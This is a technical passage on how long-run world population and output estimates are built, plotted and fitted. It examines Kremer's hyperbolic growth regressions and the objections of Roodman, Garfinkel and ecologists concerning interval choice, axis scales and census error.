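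Roodman notes that world population estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but he attributes this to authors copying and adjusting one another's work, so the agreement doesn't show that the errors are small. McEvedy and Jones wrote that their own totals agreed with earlier ones largely because of how they were constructed. Kremer got similar results when he repeated his test on series by Deevey, the economist Colin Clark and the demographer John Durand, but these are not clean replications. Durand graded Clark's estimates from A to D, and according to Newberry most received a D, meaning Clark had assumed a growth rate instead of using data for that time and place.

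Databases with regular time steps can make a few estimates look like many. HYDE's data release, *Anthropogenic land-use estimates for the Holocene*, has figures every thousand years up to 1 CE, every century up to 1700 and every decade up to 2000. Such spacing is convenient for climate models, but Roodman warns that filled-in values are harmful in studies of population growth itself. Suppose a researcher has estimates only for 1 CE and 1000, and fills in the centuries between them by assuming a constant growth rate. The plot then shows ten points at the same height, which look like strong evidence for a growth mode. If the researcher instead adds the same number of people each century, the same two estimates produce ten points that slope downward.

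A real check needs another kind of evidence. Radiocarbon dates are one candidate, and archaeologists' knowledge of past land use is another. *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* combined the knowledge of more than 250 archaeologists and found that foragers, farmers and herders had transformed much of the planet by 3,000 years ago, earlier than in the reconstructions Earth scientists commonly use. HYDE estimates early land use by multiplying population by land per person. If HYDE puts the transformation too late, early populations may have been larger than it assumes, or each person may have used more land. The archaeological finding alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

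### How researchers build early output

Maddison estimated GWP for 1 CE, 1000, 1500 and then at shorter intervals. To fill in and extend this record, Roodman multiplies population by income per person. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, he sets income at $400 a year in 1990 prices, which is Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison's estimates, with some revisions for Western Europe, give $467 in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $625 in 1500. For the dates in between, Roodman assumes that the logarithm of income changed in proportion to the logarithm of population.

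Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, his population series rises 42-fold and income rises by only 17 percent. His assumption then amounts to

income per person = constant × population^0.04

Output is population times income, so throughout those ten thousand years

output growth rate = 1.04 × population growth rate

An output plot for this period is therefore a population plot with every growth rate raised by 4 percent and the level axis slightly stretched, so it adds no evidence about whether growth accelerated.

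The multiplier changes at each of Maddison's dates. It is 0.93 from 1 CE to 1000 and 1.64 from 1000 to 1500. Even if population had grown at a constant rate, output growth would appear to jump by three quarters in the year 1000. Income may well have grown faster in the later period, but the jump falls in 1000 only because Maddison made an estimate for that year. The method also implies that income fell from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although, as Roodman acknowledges, historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death. The series probably exaggerates the fall in output over that century.

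De Long (now spelled DeLong) used a different method in 1998 to extend output back to 1,000,000 BCE. He found that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each additional percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He then applied this relation to Kremer's population growth rates. His early output figures therefore depend on both population size and its growth rate. If Kremer's data shows population growth accelerating, De Long's output figures must accelerate too.

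Roodman doubts that a relation from the industrial era holds for earlier economies, in which extra output mostly went to supporting more people. De Long's method also conflicts with Maddison's later estimates. It has income rising from $404 to $494 between 1 CE and 1000, while Maddison's estimates have it falling slightly. Even so, Hanson relied mainly on De Long's numbers, according to Open Philanthropy, where Roodman did his research. Hanson's growth modes and Kremer's hyperbola therefore describe largely the same farming-era population figures.

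Anyone using De Long's data must also choose among three versions. One assumes that income was constant before 1500, and another infers earlier income from its relation with population growth. The third multiplies the growth in output between 1800 and 2000 by four to account for new kinds of goods. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth after 1800 and nothing before, so it creates a jump in the plot. Roodman objects that goods also improved before 1800, and Newberry recommends the second version, which doesn't include the adjustment.

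The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, is a better source for individual countries than for early world totals. When Newberry added up its regional figures, the total rose sharply around 1250 and then fell gradually until about 1700. He attributed this to gaps in regional coverage that change over time.

### World or regional series

Kremer found a positive relation between population and growth in Europe, China and India separately, but he preferred world data because inventions spread. Fire, iron tools and the domestic dog eventually reached people far from where they originated. He pointed out that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use technologies invented by at least as many. If ideas cross borders, a region's growth depends on the population of the whole connected area, so plotting it against the region's own population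 uses the wrong level.

Three regions that exchanged ideas do not provide three independent tests. If growth rose in all of them after a shared set of inventions, each region's plot would slope upward even if that region's population had contributed little to them. China's long series is still worth examining. Christiano thought it was the only dataset in Garfinkel's study that one should expect to be informative by itself.

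Separate series for regions that had no contact with each other would make a better test than a world total. Before 1500 the Americas and Australia were isolated from the Old World, so a world total combines populations that could not learn from one another. But by Kremer's figures, about 97 percent of humanity lived in the Old World around 1500, so leaving out the rest hardly changes the plot. The data for the Americas are too poor for a good plot of their own. McEvedy and Jones give only seven estimates for them between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and scholars still disagree about the numbers. Guinnane cites a current range of 1.2 to 6.1 million people for North America north of Mexico City before European contact.

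### Population or output as the driver

The choice of quantity also depends on what is supposed to cause growth. In Kremer's theory, more people means more potential inventors, so population belongs on the horizontal axis. In Roodman's model, society reinvests part of its output in whatever makes it productive, including tools, skills and research. He considers GWP the better fit for that process, because a model of population alone leaves out the economy. Income per person fits worst, because a plot of it would put a large economy and a small one with the same average income at the same level, even though the large one can devote more resources to research.

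For most of history, the data cannot distinguish between these theories. In Roodman's series, population growth accounts for 96 percent of the increase in log output from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, largely because of his assumption about subsistence income. DeLong likewise says that from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE, better technology led to more people instead of better lives.

The choice between population and output makes much difference to the plot only in the modern period, when output grew much faster than population. Between 1820 and 2019, population rose about 7-fold and income per person almost 14-fold, so population growth accounts for only 43 percent of the growth in output. These two centuries also have by far the best data.

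## Computing growth rates and drawing the plot

Each point on a growth-versus-level plot comes from two neighboring estimates. If N₁ is the earlier estimate, N₂ the later one and T the number of years between them, the growth rate in percent a year is

growth rate = 100 × ln(N₂/N₁) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. By Kremer's figures, the world had 265 million people in 1000 and 320 million in 1100. The logarithm of 320/265 is 0.189, so growth averaged 0.189 percent a year over the century. The point goes at 265 million on the horizontal axis and 0.189 percent on the vertical axis.

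The logarithm matters when estimates are far apart in time. Lehman and colleagues instead divided the increase by the starting population and by the number of years. When a population doubles in a thousand years, their formula gives 0.1 percent a year, although steady growth of 0.069 percent a year would produce the same doubling. Applied to the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, it would give 0.415 percent instead of 0.037 percent. For estimates a decade apart, the two methods differ by about a tenth or less.

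The table covers thirteen of Kremer's 37 intervals. The last column divides the growth rate by the starting population in billions.

| Starting date | Population (millions) | Years averaged over | Growth per year | Growth per year per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 5,000 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 1,000 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| 4000 BCE | 7 | 1,000 | 0.069% | 9.9% |
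| 2000 BCE | 27 | 1,000 | 0.062% | 2.3% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 500 | 0.139% | 2.8% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 199 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1000 | 265 | 100 | 0.189% | 0.71% |
| 1100 | 320 | 100 | 0.118% | 0.37% |
| 1500 | 425 | 100 | 0.249% | 0.59% |
| 1700 | 610 | 50 | 0.332% | 0.54% |
| 1800 | 900 | 50 | 0.575% | 0.64% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 25 | 0.831% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 10 | 2.015% | 0.67% |

For 1900, Kremer again avoided comparing figures from two sources. McEvedy and Jones's population for 1900 and the United Nations figure for 1920 would give growth of only 0.55 percent a year, so he used McEvedy and Jones's own growth rate for 1900 to 1925.

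If the growth rate were strictly proportional to population, the last column would be constant. From 1500 onward it is fairly close to constant, staying between 0.33 and 0.72 percent per billion people in Kremer's full table, except from 1600 to 1650, when population did not grow. Before 1500 it varies much more, falling by a factor of 30 between 4000 BCE and 1 CE. At a constant 0.6 percent per billion people, the population of 7 million in 4000 BCE would have taken about 11,900 years to double, but in Kremer's data it doubled in 1,000 years.

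### Linear and logarithmic axes

Kremer drew his plot on linear axes, with population running from zero to 5 billion and growth from zero to 2 percent a year. Twenty-one of his 37 points date from before 1500. Those 21 all have populations of 360 million or less and growth rates below 0.2 percent, so they fall in a corner covering less than 1 percent of the plot. The visible upward slope comes almost entirely from the last few centuries.

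A line that looks good on these axes can be badly wrong about early history. Lehman and colleagues drew a single rising line from 10,000 BCE to the 1960s. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2025), in *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, made a similar plot and fitted a straight line to the period from about 700 CE to 1966:

growth rate = −0.46 + 0.00081 × population in millions

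This line crosses zero at a population of 568 million. At the year 1000's population of 265 million, it gives a decline of 0.25 percent a year, whereas Kremer's figures show growth of 0.19 percent. The line therefore implies that the population shrank throughout the Middle Ages, yet on linear axes it passes close to the points. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska found that putting these numbers back into the growth equation did not reproduce population history, and the negative growth rates are enough to explain why.

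They then plotted the same data on logarithmic axes, where the straight pattern began only around 700 CE and earlier periods looked quite different. They produced their 193 values by pooling several sources and smoothing the result. Neighboring values are therefore not independent, and the small wiggles in the curve are less reliable than the overall change in shape.

The same change appears in Kremer's unsmoothed figures. Between 4000 BCE and 1100, population rose 46-fold and the growth rate 1.7-fold. The local slope is the ratio of the two logarithms:

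ln(0.118/0.069) / ln(320/7) = 0.14

If the growth rate had been strictly proportional to population, it would also have risen 46-fold, to 3.2 percent a year. Even with a B of 0.5, it would have reached 0.47 percent, four times the rate in the table. Between 1700 and 1960, by contrast, population rose 4.9-fold and the growth rate 6.1-fold, which gives a slope of about 1.1.

A slope computed from two points can change a lot with the choice of points, especially where growth was slow. If the first stretch ends in 1000 instead of 1100, its slope doubles to 0.28, and if it ends in 1 CE, the slope is −0.07. A least-squares line through all the intervals with positive growth that start between 4000 BCE and 1100 has a slope of 0.04. The modern slope changes proportionally less, falling from 1.1 to 0.9 if that stretch ends in 1900. Under all of these choices, the modern slope is much steeper than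 the earlier one.

Logarithmic axes cannot show zero or negative growth, which rules out four of Kremer's intervals: 200 to 400, 1200 to 1300, 1300 to 1400, and 1600 to 1650. Omitting them makes growth over the period look faster than it was. One can instead mark them along the bottom edge of the plot or merge them with neighboring intervals. Merging 1200 to 1500 into one interval, for example, gives growth of 0.055 percent a year. One can also make only the population axis logarithmic. This spreads out the early points and keeps the zero and negative values, but a growth rate strictly proportional to population then appears as a steepening curve instead of a straight line.

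Logarithmic axes also give the most space to the earliest estimates, which are the least reliable. Kremer argued that these estimates do less harm than they seem to, because prehistoric growth was certainly tiny even if nobody knows the exact rate. He thought the error in the growth rate for 300,000 to 25,000 BCE was probably smaller, in percentage points, than the error for 1600 to 1650. This is a good defense of a line fitted on linear axes, but not of one fitted on logarithmic axes, where mistaking 0.001 percent for 0.002 percent moves a point as far as mistaking 1 percent for 2 percent. Linear axes are adequate for checking whether modern growth was much faster than ancient growth, but logarithmic axes are needed to see whether growth accelerated within the farming era.

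### How the choice of interval can create acceleration

Kremer used growth rates averaged over long periods to argue that acceleration began well before the industrial revolution. Growth averaged 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.073 percent from 1 CE to 1600. The rate apparently doubled, but the comparison depends heavily on where the first interval starts.

| Start of first interval | Growth per year to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 CE to 1600 | Later rate divided by earlier |
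|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 0.037% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| 5000 BCE | 0.071% | 0.073% | 1.0 |
| 4000 BCE | 0.080% | 0.073% | 0.9 |
| 1000 BCE | 0.122% | 0.073% | 0.6 |

The acceleration disappears if one starts in 5000 BCE, and turns into a slowdown if one starts later. This is because the population in Kremer's data grows by only a million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Those five thousand years of near-stagnation halve the average growth rate for the whole period before 1 CE, and they affect the local slope even more. Measured up to 1100, the slope is 0.14 from 4000 BCE, 0.30 from 5000 BCE and 0.75 from 10,000 BCE. Including a single early point can therefore make the farming era look almost hyperbolic, even though its growth rate otherwise barely rises with population.

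Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, calculated that McEvedy and Jones's later prehistoric figures follow exponential growth of about 0.06 percent a year. Extended backward, that rate would leave no people by 30,000 BCE. In his view, McEvedy and Jones therefore had to stop the exponential in 7000 BCE and assume stagnation before it to connect their figures with the remote past. Growth must have accelerated at some point, since people existed long before 30,000 BCE, but if Fowler is right, the date of the acceleration in these figures reflects how McEvedy and Jones joined two sets of guesses.

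The average growth rate also depends on the end date. From 1 CE, it is 0.073 percent a year if the interval ends in 1600, 0.061 percent if it ends in 1500, and 0.052 percent if it ends in 1400. Using equal intervals leaves less room for such choices. In successive millennia from 5000 BCE, growth in Kremer's data averaged 0.034, 0.069, 0.066, 0.062, 0.122 and 0.044 percent a year, with no steady rise. From 1000 to 1990, it averaged 0.303 percent.

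### What long and unequal intervals do to the points

Most of the growth between 1000 and 1990 took place near the end, when there were billions of people, but the plot pairs the average growth rate for the whole period with the 265 million people alive at the start. This gives a growth rate of 1.14 percent per billion people, about twice the usual value for the last few centuries.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for strict proportionality. If the growth rate is s times the level, a population takes (1/N₁ − 1/N₂)/s years to grow from N₁ to N₂. Dividing the logarithm of N₂/N₁ by this time gives the average growth rate:

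average growth rate = s × ln(N₂/N₁) / (1/N₁ − 1/N₂)

This average is 1.39 times the growth rate at the start of the interval if the population doubles, and 2.56 times if it grows tenfold. This effect explains why the coefficient on population in Kremer's regressions roughly doubled when he kept only intervals of about 200 years. In the last of these, from 1800 to 1990, population grew almost sixfold.

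Shorter intervals reduce the problem, as does plotting the growth rate against the geometric mean of the starting and ending populations, √(N₁ × N₂), instead of the starting population. When the population doubles, the geometric mean is 1.41 times the starting level, almost exactly what strict proportionality requires. When it grows tenfold, the geometric mean is 3.16 times the starting level, which overcorrects, so this method works best when the population no more than doubles within an interval.

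But short intervals make the growth rates noisier. If two estimates a century apart each have a typical error of 10 percent, and the errors are independent, the annual growth rate between them has a typical error of 0.14 percentage points. That is as large as most medieval growth rates. If the estimates are a thousand years apart, the typical error falls to 0.014 points. Intervals can vary widely within a single series. In Roodman's output series, the first two estimates are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

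Real events such as wars and good harvests also add noise. Their effects partly cancel out over a long interval, so if they occur at random, the variance of the average growth rate should be proportional to 1/T, where T is the interval's length. Kremer checked this by comparing the squared distances of his points from the fitted line with the length of each interval, and found roughly this relation. After he accounted for length, the date had no significant effect on the squared distances. A point that represents a millennium should therefore get more weight than one that represents a decade, and can be drawn larger to show this.

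### Errors in the starting level

As Kremer recognized, random errors in the population figures tilt the plot downward, even if growth has nothing to do with population. The starting population sets a point's horizontal position and is also used to calculate its growth rate, so overestimating it moves the point to the right and down.

Ecologists have faced this problem for decades because they draw the same plot for animal populations. They plot growth per head against population size and usually look for a falling line, a sign that crowding slows growth. They estimate the carrying capacity as the population size at which the line crosses zero. Random error also produces a falling line, so they can see crowding where there is none. In *Census error and the detection of density dependence*, Freckleton, Watkinson and colleagues (2006) attributed this false result to using each count both as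 the population size and to calculate growth. An error in one year's count therefore causes an equal and opposite error in the calculated change to the next year.

Better counts would not remove the problem entirely. In *Detecting and Estimating Density Dependence in Wildlife Populations* (2012), Lebreton and Gimenez show that short series give a false downward slope even when every count is exact. An unusually good year raises the population, so the ordinary year after it shows slower growth at a higher level. By their correction, the false slope is about 4 divided by the number of censuses, or 0.13 for thirty censuses. When they simulated populations whose growth did not depend on their size and added counting errors, the false slope became much steeper as the errors grew.

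In studies of human growth, the bias is in the opposite direction from the effect researchers are looking for. It cannot explain the upward slope since 1700, but it might explain why the farming era looks so flat. *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea*, a study of young shellfish, describes a useful check, which is to assume that density has no effect and work out how much census error would produce the observed slope. For the farming era, the check can be reversed to work out how much error would flatten a real upward slope.

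If each estimate has an independent error of typical size σ, as a fraction of the population, the false change in the growth rate per unit of log population is roughly

−σ² × (average of 1/T) / V

where V is the variance of log population over the period. For Kremer's thirteen intervals starting between 4000 BCE and 1100, V is about 1.4 and the average of 1/T is 0.0045. With errors of 20 percent, the growth rate would falsely appear to fall by about 0.05 percentage points over the period. That could hide a B of about 0.15. Errors of 40 percent could hide a B of about 0.35. To hide a B of 0.5, the errors would have to be around 60 percent in every estimate, and independent of one another. Random error could therefore conceal a weak dependence on population, but hardly strict proportionality. Errors that reflect the estimators' own assumptions are another matter, since they could tilt the plot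 either way.

The geometric mean helps here too. An overestimate of the first value still lowers the growth rate, but an equal overestimate of the second raises it, and both move the point to the right by the same amount. If the two errors are typically similar in size, the tilt cancels out. Early estimates are usually worse than later ones, so a slight downward tilt would remain.

Ecologists now prefer a more elaborate remedy, the state-space model. It has one equation for how the true population changes and another for how the count differs from the truth. Lebreton and Gimenez recommend it over any method that ignores counting error, but warn that it can still fail with short series. It gave an implausible growth rate of 38 percent a year for small populations when applied to thirty years of snow goose counts in Quebec. *Estimability of density dependence in models of time series data*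 (2008) reports that much of the difficulty goes away if the size of the counting error is known. Repeating the count can measure that error for birds, but not for the world population in 1 CE, and the published error ranges rest partly on judgment.

Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, brought the ecologists' plot back to humans, using annual world population since 1800. To test how robust their slopes were, they redrew each population figure at random 10,000 times and recomputed the growth rates. They allowed errors of 5 percent before 1950, 2 percent until 1961 and 1 percent after that. This is a harsh test for the early years. If two neighboring figures are 5 percent off in opposite directions, the growth rate between them is off by 10 percentage points, when true growth was mostly below 1 percent. Over fifty years, the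 same errors would change the annual growth rate by only 0.2 points. Estimates for neighboring years probably share most of their error, so independent draws exaggerate the noise. The draws also add new errors to those already in the data, so they test how fragile a slope is without correcting its tilt.

### Plotting one over the level against time

One can avoid computing growth rates altogether by plotting 1/N against the date. If growth is strictly proportional to population, then dN/dt = sN², and so

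d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −s

If growth follows the law with B equal to one, the plot of 1/N against time is a straight line that falls by s every year. The plot bends upward when growth is slower than the law predicts and downward when it is faster. Exponential growth gives a curve that falls ever more gently. Yakovenko notes that physicists routinely use such plots for quantities that head toward infinity, but he knew of no earlier example in demography. For any other positive B, 1 divided by N to the power B falls in a straight line instead.

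The slope of this plot measures growth per billion people, as does the last column of the first table. In Kremer's data, 1/N (with N in billions) falls from 5.88 in 1 CE to 3.77 in 1000, or 0.0021 a year. From 1700 to 1960 it falls by 0.0050 a year. These slopes correspond to growth of 0.21 and 0.50 percent a year per billion people. Fowler fitted one straight line up to 1600 and another after that, and got 0.21 and 0.51, with average errors of 12 percent and 4.3 percent.

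As with von Foerster's curve, however, a close fit on this plot is weak evidence about early growth rates. A line drawn between Kremer's values for 1 CE and 1000 implies growth that rises from 0.037 percent a year in the first two centuries to 0.053 percent in the last two. The growth rates in his table for the five two-century intervals are 0.056, zero, 0.026, 0.048 and 0.093 percent. These points would be scattered widely around the prediction on a growth-versus-level plot, yet 1/N never departs from the line by more than about 8 percent.

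The vertical scale causes a further difficulty. In Kremer's data, 1/N is 143 in 4000 BCE, 5.9 in 1 CE and 0.33 in 1960. A plot that begins in 4000 BCE therefore devotes 96 percent of its height to the time before 1 CE, and squeezes everything since then into the rest. This is the reverse of what happens with linear growth-versus-level axes. In practice, many such plots start later. Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, displays a fitted line only from the year 1000, partly because of a long gap in the data before that date. His equation is

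1/N = 8.724 − 0.004267 × year

In 1 CE, this implies a population of 115 million, compared with Kremer's 170 million. Nielsen attributes the mismatch in his own data to a transition from a fast hyperbola to a slower one between about 500 BCE and 500 CE. He also points out that taking reciprocals magnifies errors at low populations, so part of any early mismatch may come from errors in the population estimates.

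The reciprocal plot makes it easy to see what a single strictly proportional law implies for the early population figures. If 1/N had always fallen by 0.0050 a year, as it did after 1700, and the population in 1 CE was 170 million, there would have been about 39 million people in 4000 BCE and 18 million in 10,000 BCE. Kremer's figures are 7 million and 4 million. The 18 million is also more than twice the upper end of HYDE's error range for 10,000 BCE.

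## Fitting a line: Kremer's regressions on population

Kremer used a theory of invention to derive that the population growth rate is strictly proportional to the population level, then tested this by fitting a straight line to a plot of one against the other. The line fits so well that it became the main statistical evidence for hyperbolic population growth. Its value as evidence about the period before 1700 depends on which of his 37 data points produce the fit.

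### Why growth should be proportional to population

In the model, people use technology to produce output from land:

output = A × N^a × L^(1−a)

Here A is the level of technology, N is population, L is land, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Because the amount of land is fixed, Kremer sets L to one. Dividing by N then gives

income per person = A / N^(1−a)

Income per person therefore falls as more people share the same land, and rises as technology improves.

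The next assumption is Malthusian. Population grows when income is above a subsistence level m and shrinks when income is below it. In the simple version of the model population adjusts at once, so income always equals m and technology must equal m × N^(1−a). It follows that

growth rate of N = growth rate of A / (1 − a)

Kremer took one third as a generous estimate of 1 − a, the share of output that goes to landowners. With that value, population grows three times as fast as technology, so doubling the level of technology lets the same land support eight times as many people.

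The last assumption concerns ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = c × N

where c is research productivity per person. Combining the last two equations gives

growth rate of N = [c / (1 − a)] × N

This is the growth law with B equal to one. On linear axes, the points should lie along a rising line through the origin. If technology improved at a pace unrelated to population, the points would lie along a flat line above zero.

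### When earlier ideas make later ones easier or harder

The exponent of one depends on how new ideas build on old ones. Kremer also considered a more general equation, which the economist Charles Jones had proposed:

yearly increase in A = c × N^ψ × A^φ

The power φ measures how existing technology affects further progress. When φ is 1, an invention raises technology by the same percentage at any stage of history. When φ is 0, it adds the same absolute amount, so the percentage shrinks as technology grows. When φ is negative, even the absolute amount shrinks, because earlier discoveries have used up the easy ones. The power ψ measures how total research depends on the number of people. It is above 1 if people in larger populations stimulate one another or can specialize more, and below 1 if they duplicate one another's work.

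Dividing by A and again replacing A with m × N^(1−a) gives a growth rate proportional to N^B, where

B = ψ − (1 − a)(1 − φ)

If ψ is 1 and land's share is one third, B is 1 when φ is 1, two thirds when φ is 0, and one half when φ is −0.5. Growth becomes exponential only when φ falls to −2. If land's share is just 0.1, which Kremer considered for an economy that also uses capital, B is 0.9 when φ is 0. Under the theory, growth rates can therefore rise more slowly than population, and most of these versions still lead to a singularity if nothing intervenes.

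The formula also shows that a rising line cannot by itself prove that people cause the growth. If ψ is 0 and φ is 4, B is again 1, but population has no effect on technology, which accelerates by itself while population follows. Kremer used modern evidence to reject this explanation. With φ at 4, each doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times higher. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but income growth certainly did not exceed 3.5 percent a year in the twentieth century. He concluded that φ is at most 1, so B can be near 1 only if ψ is also about 1 or higher.

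### The fitted lines

Kremer regressed the growth rate, in percent a year, on population in billions. The table gives his results, with standard errors in brackets. R-squared is the share of the variation in growth rates that the line accounts for.

| Data | Intervals | Slope | Intercept | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1,000,000 BCE–1990 | 37 | 0.524 (0.026) | −0.002 (0.036) | 0.92 |
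| World, from 200 BCE | 27 | 0.537 (0.033) | −0.032 (0.054) | 0.91 |
| World, weighted by length of interval | 37 | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.0004 (0.001) | 0.62 |
| World, from 200 BCE, weighted | 27 | 0.548 (0.038) | −0.057 (0.025) | 0.79 |
| World, evenly spaced, from 200 BCE | 11 | 1.11 (0.16) | −0.190 (0.060) | 0.85 |
| Durand's world estimates | 5 | 0.816 (0.062) | −0.194 (0.054) | 0.98 |
| Deevey's world estimates | 10 | 0.522 (0.030) | 0.017 (0.019) | 0.98 |
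| Clark's world estimates | 18 | 0.497 (0.058) | −0.060 (0.070) | 0.82 |
| Europe, 200 BCE–1975 | 22 | 1.55 (0.32) | 0.080 (0.065) | 0.55 |
| China, 200 BCE–1975 | 22 | 1.21 (0.41) | 0.021 (0.108) | 0.30 |
| India, 200 BCE–1975 | 22 | 4.08 (0.48) | −0.275 (0.086) | 0.78 |

In the first regression, population growth is about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. The slope is twenty times its standard error, and the intercept is almost exactly zero, as the theory requires. The evenly spaced version has a steeper slope mainly because growth accelerates within its long intervals.

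If ideas cross borders, the regional slopes should be steeper than the world slope. China had about 26 percent of the world's people in 1500. If that share stayed constant, an increase of one billion people in China would accompany an increase of almost four billion worldwide. Dividing the world slope of 0.524 by each region's share in 1500 gives expected slopes of 2.0 for China, 2.1 for India and 2.7 for Europe. The fitted slopes are all positive, but each differs from its expected value by a factor of nearly two.

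Kremer also estimated the exponent instead of assuming that it was one. The weighted estimates were 1.03 with the full sample and 1.22 without the last two intervals, which cover 1970 to 1990. His table gives unweighted estimates of 1.43 for the full sample and 0.91 for the shorter one, but these appear to be swapped. Growth leveled off after 1970, so leaving out those years should raise the exponent, as it does in the weighted estimates. Also, in the full sample, a curve with an exponent of 1.43 explains only 87 percent of the variation, less than the straight line does. Kremer advised taking all four estimates "with a grain of salt" because a wide range of exponents fits almost equally well.

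A high R-squared is less impressive when both quantities rise over time, but Kremer pointed out that not every rising variable would explain growth rates well. The calendar year has almost no explanatory power once population is in the regression, because growth rates have risen far faster than the date. But an exponential function of the year, with a well-chosen rate, can take away all of population's explanatory power. Kremer's reply to this was that few economic variables grew exponentially over the period. A growth rate that depends on the date can thus fit as well as one that depends on the level of population, so the case for population rests partly on the theory.

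### Kremer's checks on the errors

Short intervals give noisier growth rates, which can make a regression's standard errors unreliable, so Kremer repeated the regressions with each interval weighted by its length. In the full sample, the first interval lasts 700,000 years and the second 275,000, and together they get 97 percent of the total weight. Both have tiny populations and almost no growth, so they force the line to pass very close to the origin. A line required to pass through the origin has the same slope, 0.504. The near-zero intercept in the weighted regression therefore reflects how slowly the population of early humans grew and is not evidence about growth among farmers.

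Long runs of errors on the same side of the line would suggest that the true relation has a different shape. The Durbin-Watson statistic checks for such runs by comparing each error with the one before. It is near 2 when neighboring errors are unrelated and falls toward 0 when they are alike. It is 1.10 in the first regression and 0.84 in the weighted version of the full sample. With 37 observations, values below about 1.4 normally count as evidence that neighboring errors are related. Kremer took some reassurance from a further test, which narrowly rejected, at the 1 percent level, the possibility that the errors drift ever further from the line. The test statistic was −4.25, and the threshold was −4.23.

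Kremer suspected that the low Durbin-Watson values came from a change in the relation around 200 BCE. He tested for breaks with the Chow test, which compares one line for the whole period with separate lines before and after a chosen date. The weighted regression showed no break at 200 BCE, but the unweighted one suggested a higher intercept before then. When he allowed for breaks in both 200 BCE and 1970, the Durbin-Watson statistic for the years between them rose to 1.73. He thought the settlement of new land and biological evolution might have added to early growth. He also warned that the break could be due to chance, since a researcher who searches the data for break dates will find some.

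For 1970, the weighted regression again showed little sign of a break, but the unweighted regression showed one. Kremer was inclined to believe the 1970 break was real regardless of the test results, because rising incomes, not war or disease, had slowed population growth.

The test for a break at 1800 matters most for choosing between one accelerating curve and separate eras. Kremer found no break in the full sample, but he did find one when he left out the years after 1970. A line through the intervals that start between 1800 and 1960 has a slope of 0.77, much steeper than the 0.52 for all of history. Adding the two intervals after 1970 lowers the slope to 0.46, close to the overall figure, so the late twentieth-century slowdown hides the break. Because Kremer attributed the slowdown to a separate cause, the shorter sample is the fairer test, and it counts against a single unchanged line.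 He accepted that research productivity may have risen around 1800, or that a group of related inventions may have arrived together.

### Do the modern points carry the result?

The four intervals since 1950 account for 63 percent of the variation in growth rates in Kremer's data and 65 percent of the variation in population. The points are typically about 0.17 percentage points away from his line, which is nearly as large as the fastest growth rate in any interval before 1500. A line can therefore be badly wrong about every earlier century and still have an R-squared of 0.92.

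In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel objected that such regressions mainly detect a lasting increase in the growth rate, whatever its cause. He gave the example of a population that does not grow before 1700 and grows 2 percent a year afterward. A similar case shows how strong the false result can be. Suppose world population grew by 0.05 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to 1700, reaching 610 million, and then grew by 0.75 percent a year. It would have reached about 5 billion in 1980, not far from the true figure. Neither growth rate depends on population, yet a line fitted to this history at Kremer's dates has a slope of 0.18, eight times its standard error, and an R-squared of 0.68.

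Roodman replied that Garfinkel's counterexample ignored the errors, which Kremer had at least examined. He has a point, because the Durbin-Watson statistic in the two-rate history above is only 0.43, low enough to show that the line is the wrong model. But real history also contains plagues, wars and mistaken estimates, and this noise would raise the statistic. A value of 1.10 could come from noisy data in which growth had changed in a step, so it does not establish that the line is the right model.

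The more direct test leaves out the modern points. A line through the 24 intervals that begin before 1700 has a slope of 0.18, with a standard error of 0.09, and an intercept of 0.04. At the 1960 population of 3 billion, this line implies growth of 0.57 percent a year, but actual growth was 2 percent. The early data show some sign that growth rose with population, but the slope is only about a third of the slope in the full sample.

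Kremer knew the relation weakened in some shorter samples. Without weights, population was a significant predictor in samples ending between 4000 BCE and the second century CE, lost significance as the Roman Empire declined, and lost it again after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. With weights, it was significant in every sample ending after 4000 BCE. He preferred the weighted result because it gives less importance to brief disasters.

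That result depends on where the sample begins. The next table gives weighted slopes for Kremer's data up to 1500.

| Start of sample | Weighted slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 BCE | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 5000 BCE | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 200 BCE | 0.17 | 0.28 |

When the sample includes the first million years, the line has to pass through the origin, and any growth among farmers makes the slope positive. The significant result therefore shows that farming populations grew faster than foraging ones, which Hanson's growth modes also predict. Within the farming era, the slope is indistinguishable from zero. The sample from 200 BCE is too short and noisy to support a conclusion either way.

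Garfinkel fitted the power law itself, growth rate = s × N^B, to the data from 10,000 BCE to 1700. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he reported a confidence interval for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. As he added later points one by one, B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750, and it was significantly below one throughout. When he weighted the data by interval length, B was significantly positive for most of the period, but that result came mainly from the interval between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that interval, B again did not become significantly positive until about the industrial revolution. He also compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola in which the growth rate is strictly proportional to N, and the exponential fitted better from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before industrialization.

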